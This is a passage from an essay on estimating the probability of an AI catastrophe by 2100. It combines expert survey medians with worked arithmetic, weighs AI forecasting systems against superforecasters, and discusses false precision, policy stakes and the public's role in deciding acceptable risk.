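The sum also leaves out the moderate scenario, which the economists considered the most likely, at 47.4%. They gave slow progress 38.6%. If moderate progress carried the same 2% risk as slow progress, their weights would give a total of 3.1%. If it carried a 5% risk, the total would be

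0.386 × 2% + 0.474 × 5% + 0.140 × 10% ≈ 4.5%

and if it were as dangerous as rapid progress, about 6.9%. The sum therefore depends at least as much on the scenario it omits as on the exact chance of rapid progress.

Progress could also stall. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) includes a scenario from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, in which AI in 2030 can do roughly what it could in 2025. The panel's slow scenario assumes more progress than that. A stall at the 2025 level looks much less likely after the advances of 2026, but progress could still stop later. Even if the risk under slow progress were 1% instead of 2%, the original 4% would fall only to about 3.3%.

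A subtler problem is that the 2% and the 10% are medians, and they may not come from the same person. Take three imaginary experts:

| Expert | Chance of rapid progress | Risk if slow | Risk if rapid | Overall estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 1% | 10% | 1.9% |
| B | 25% | 2% | 40% | 11.5% |
| C | 60% | 5% | 5% | 5.0% |
| Median | 25% | 2% | 10% | 5.0% |

All three have done their arithmetic correctly. But applying the same formula to the medians gives 4%, while the median of their overall estimates is 5%. The same gap in the real panel, whose median for the overall risk was also 5%, therefore doesn't show that the experts contradicted themselves. The 5% is the better starting point, because each expert combined her own beliefs before anyone took a median.

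### AI forecasters as another source

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that AI systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. On questions taken from prediction markets, it was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median. Earlier in the year, the institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* had put superforecasters 0.017 Brier points ahead and had projected parity for November 2026.

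"Statistically indistinguishable" means the test could not detect a difference, though one may exist. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it has to compare people and machines on different questions and adjust for the questions' difficulty. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

The blogger Dominus (2026) points out that forecasters receive the current market price with each market question, so they can score well by copying it. By 11 August the benchmark had tested 527 forecasters. Of those with enough settled market questions to judge, 442 had done worse than the price, and none had clearly beaten it after allowing for the number of tests. This weakens the evidence for Cassi's skill and the superforecasters', because their median didn't clearly beat the price either.

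Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* argues that an AI tied to market prices will repeat the market's mistakes. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, markets swung towards the view that the US central bank would stop raising interest rates. Superforecasters hardly changed their forecasts, and they were right. This is a single example, and Good Judgment chose it and sells superforecasters' predictions, but the company has also argued for using people and AI together.

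Scott Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) describes a more direct contest, the spring round of the Metaculus Cup, in which people and AIs answered the same fifty or so questions. People came first and second, and an AI came third. Luck matters a great deal with so few questions, and Alexander concludes that the best people and the best AIs are too close to separate. That seems a fair reading of the evidence for short-term questions.

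A forecast for 2100 is very different from those questions. Alexander asked two AI forecasters about the chances of a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, enforced by cryptographic checks on data centres. They answered 1% and 2.2%. He supports such a treaty and did not accept their answers, because they had little record on events so strange. He admits that this looks bad, since he had just complained about people who ignore good forecasts. But his reason is sound, and it also applies to forecasts he might have welcomed.

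The same two systems also put the chance that the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040 at 7% and 8.8%, and a human superforecaster put it at 5–10%. These forecasts are reassuringly consistent, but that doesn't necessarily make them accurate, since different systems may use similar models and read the same websites.

AI forecasters are therefore most useful for the claims in step 3 that will prove true or false within a year or two. One of them gave Alexander its answer about colds in five minutes for $8, so a reader could afford to ask about every claim on her list. She should read the forecasters' reasons as well as their numbers. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) publishes the reasons of three AI forecasters and, for six events, the median estimate of human experts.

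For catastrophe by 2100, it is safer to treat AI models as one extra source. The estimate from the institute's group of four leading models was 12.3%. Weighting that figure at a quarter and the experts' 5% at three quarters gives about 6.8%. Even a quarter may be too much, because the models may mostly repeat their training text and the companies that build them have a stake in what people believe about AI.

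### From one number to a range

Step 6 allows for mistakes in the whole approach. If there is a one-in-five chance that the reasoning behind the 5% estimate is wrong, the corrected estimate depends on what the risk would be in that case. It is 4.2% if that risk is 1%, and 10% if it is 30%. Nobody knows which risk to use, so giving a single corrected estimate would hide the most uncertain part of the calculation.

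A reasonable estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 is about 5%, though careful people could defend anything from 2% to 12%. The inputs in the table cover most of that range, and the AI models' estimate is just above it. Some experts' estimates fall well outside it, including the sceptics' 0.12% and the concerned group's 20% in 2023. The range shows how much the pooled estimate changes under different reasonable assumptions, and does not imply that all experts agree.

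The report also needs a date, because an estimate of catastrophe can go out of date as fast as the forecasts it relies on. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, the median forecast for when machines will outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier between two large surveys a year apart.

It should finally name the events that would change it. From May 2022 to October 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute experimented with "conditional trees", sets of nearer questions that help to predict a distant outcome, and analysed how much the answer to each would be worth. Suppose a woman starts at 5% and gives a 10% chance to a serious AI accident by 2030. If it happens, she will raise her estimate to 14%, and if it doesn't, she will lower it to 4%. On average she expects her estimate to move by

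0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.8 percentage points

Now suppose she agrees with the panel's median expert that there is a 50% chance a government will restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. If a restriction would lower her estimate to 4.5% and its absence would raise it to 5.5%, the expected movement is only 0.5 points, so she should watch more closely for the accident. For both events, her possible future estimates, weighted by their probabilities, average 5%. If they averaged 7%, she would already have a reason to raise her estimate to 7%.

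It isn't obvious whether an accident should raise or lower her estimate of the risk. It would show that AI can do serious harm, but some of the panel's forecasters expected warning events to lead to protections before anything killed a tenth of humanity. If she writes down her reasoning in advance, she will find it harder to claim afterwards that whatever happened supported her view.

### False precision

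Axios warns that there is "no scientific way to determine the odds of AI killing off humanity". This is true if it means that nobody can measure the risk the way engineers measure the failure rate of a pump. That is a good reason to ignore the difference between 3.0% and 3.1%, and to distrust anyone who reports an estimate for 2100 to a decimal place.

Refusing to give a number doesn't remove the uncertainty. One person may call a danger "unlikely" and mean 20%, while another means 1 in 10,000, and they can agree on the word without noticing that they disagree about the risk. A rough range makes the disagreement visible. Some people object that a figure such as an 11% chance of winning an election is too precise, which Alexander calls one of the worst objections to forecasting. He is probably right about elections, because forecasters can check their record over many of them. The objection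 is stronger for AI catastrophe, where "about 5%, perhaps 2% to 12%" is as exact as the evidence allows.

### Large stakes

The probability of a catastrophe matters even when very many lives are at risk. An event that killed a tenth of humanity would kill more than 800 million people. Suppose a safety measure would cut the risk of such an event by a tenth. If the risk is 5%, the measure would lower it to 4.5% and save 4 million lives on average (0.005 × 800 million). If the risk is 0.001%, the measure would save only 800 lives on average.

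Either figure might be enough to justify a measure that costs little. If the measure would also delay new medicines that would have saved a million people, the two sides balance when the risk of catastrophe is 1.25%, because a tenth of that, multiplied by 800 million, is a million lives. The measure is worthwhile at every figure from 2% to 12%, but not at the sceptics' 0.12%. A government therefore needs to know whether the risk is probably above or below 1.25%, not whether it is 4% or 7%.

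People who count the future generations that extinction would prevent will think a danger worth acting on at a much lower probability. But someone can invent a story with enormous stakes about almost any technology, so the size of the stakes alone isn't enough to decide which danger to fund first.

### Who decides what is acceptable

A government given a 5% estimate of a risk still has to decide whether to accept it. People can agree on what will probably happen and still want different policies. In Karger and colleagues' study, the median economist and the median member of the public both expected the American economy to grow by about 2.5% a year up to 2030. Yet only 13.7% of the economists supported a job guarantee in response to AI, while the public supported both broad measures like that one and narrower ones such as retraining. More accurate growth forecasts would not resolve that disagreement,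 because it is partly about what a government owes its citizens.

The public therefore has a strong claim to decide how much risk to accept, and in exchange for what. It should also have a say in which harms are counted. Researchers who design a survey to count deaths but not permanent loss of control have already made a value judgement. Stories can help here in a way that probabilities can't, because they let people imagine a future in some detail and work out what they would object to.

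Public opinion is still not a good measure of the size of the danger. The public's estimate for the panel's smaller disaster was little more than half the experts'. If the experts are right, many people who accept the risk of such accidents underestimate it.
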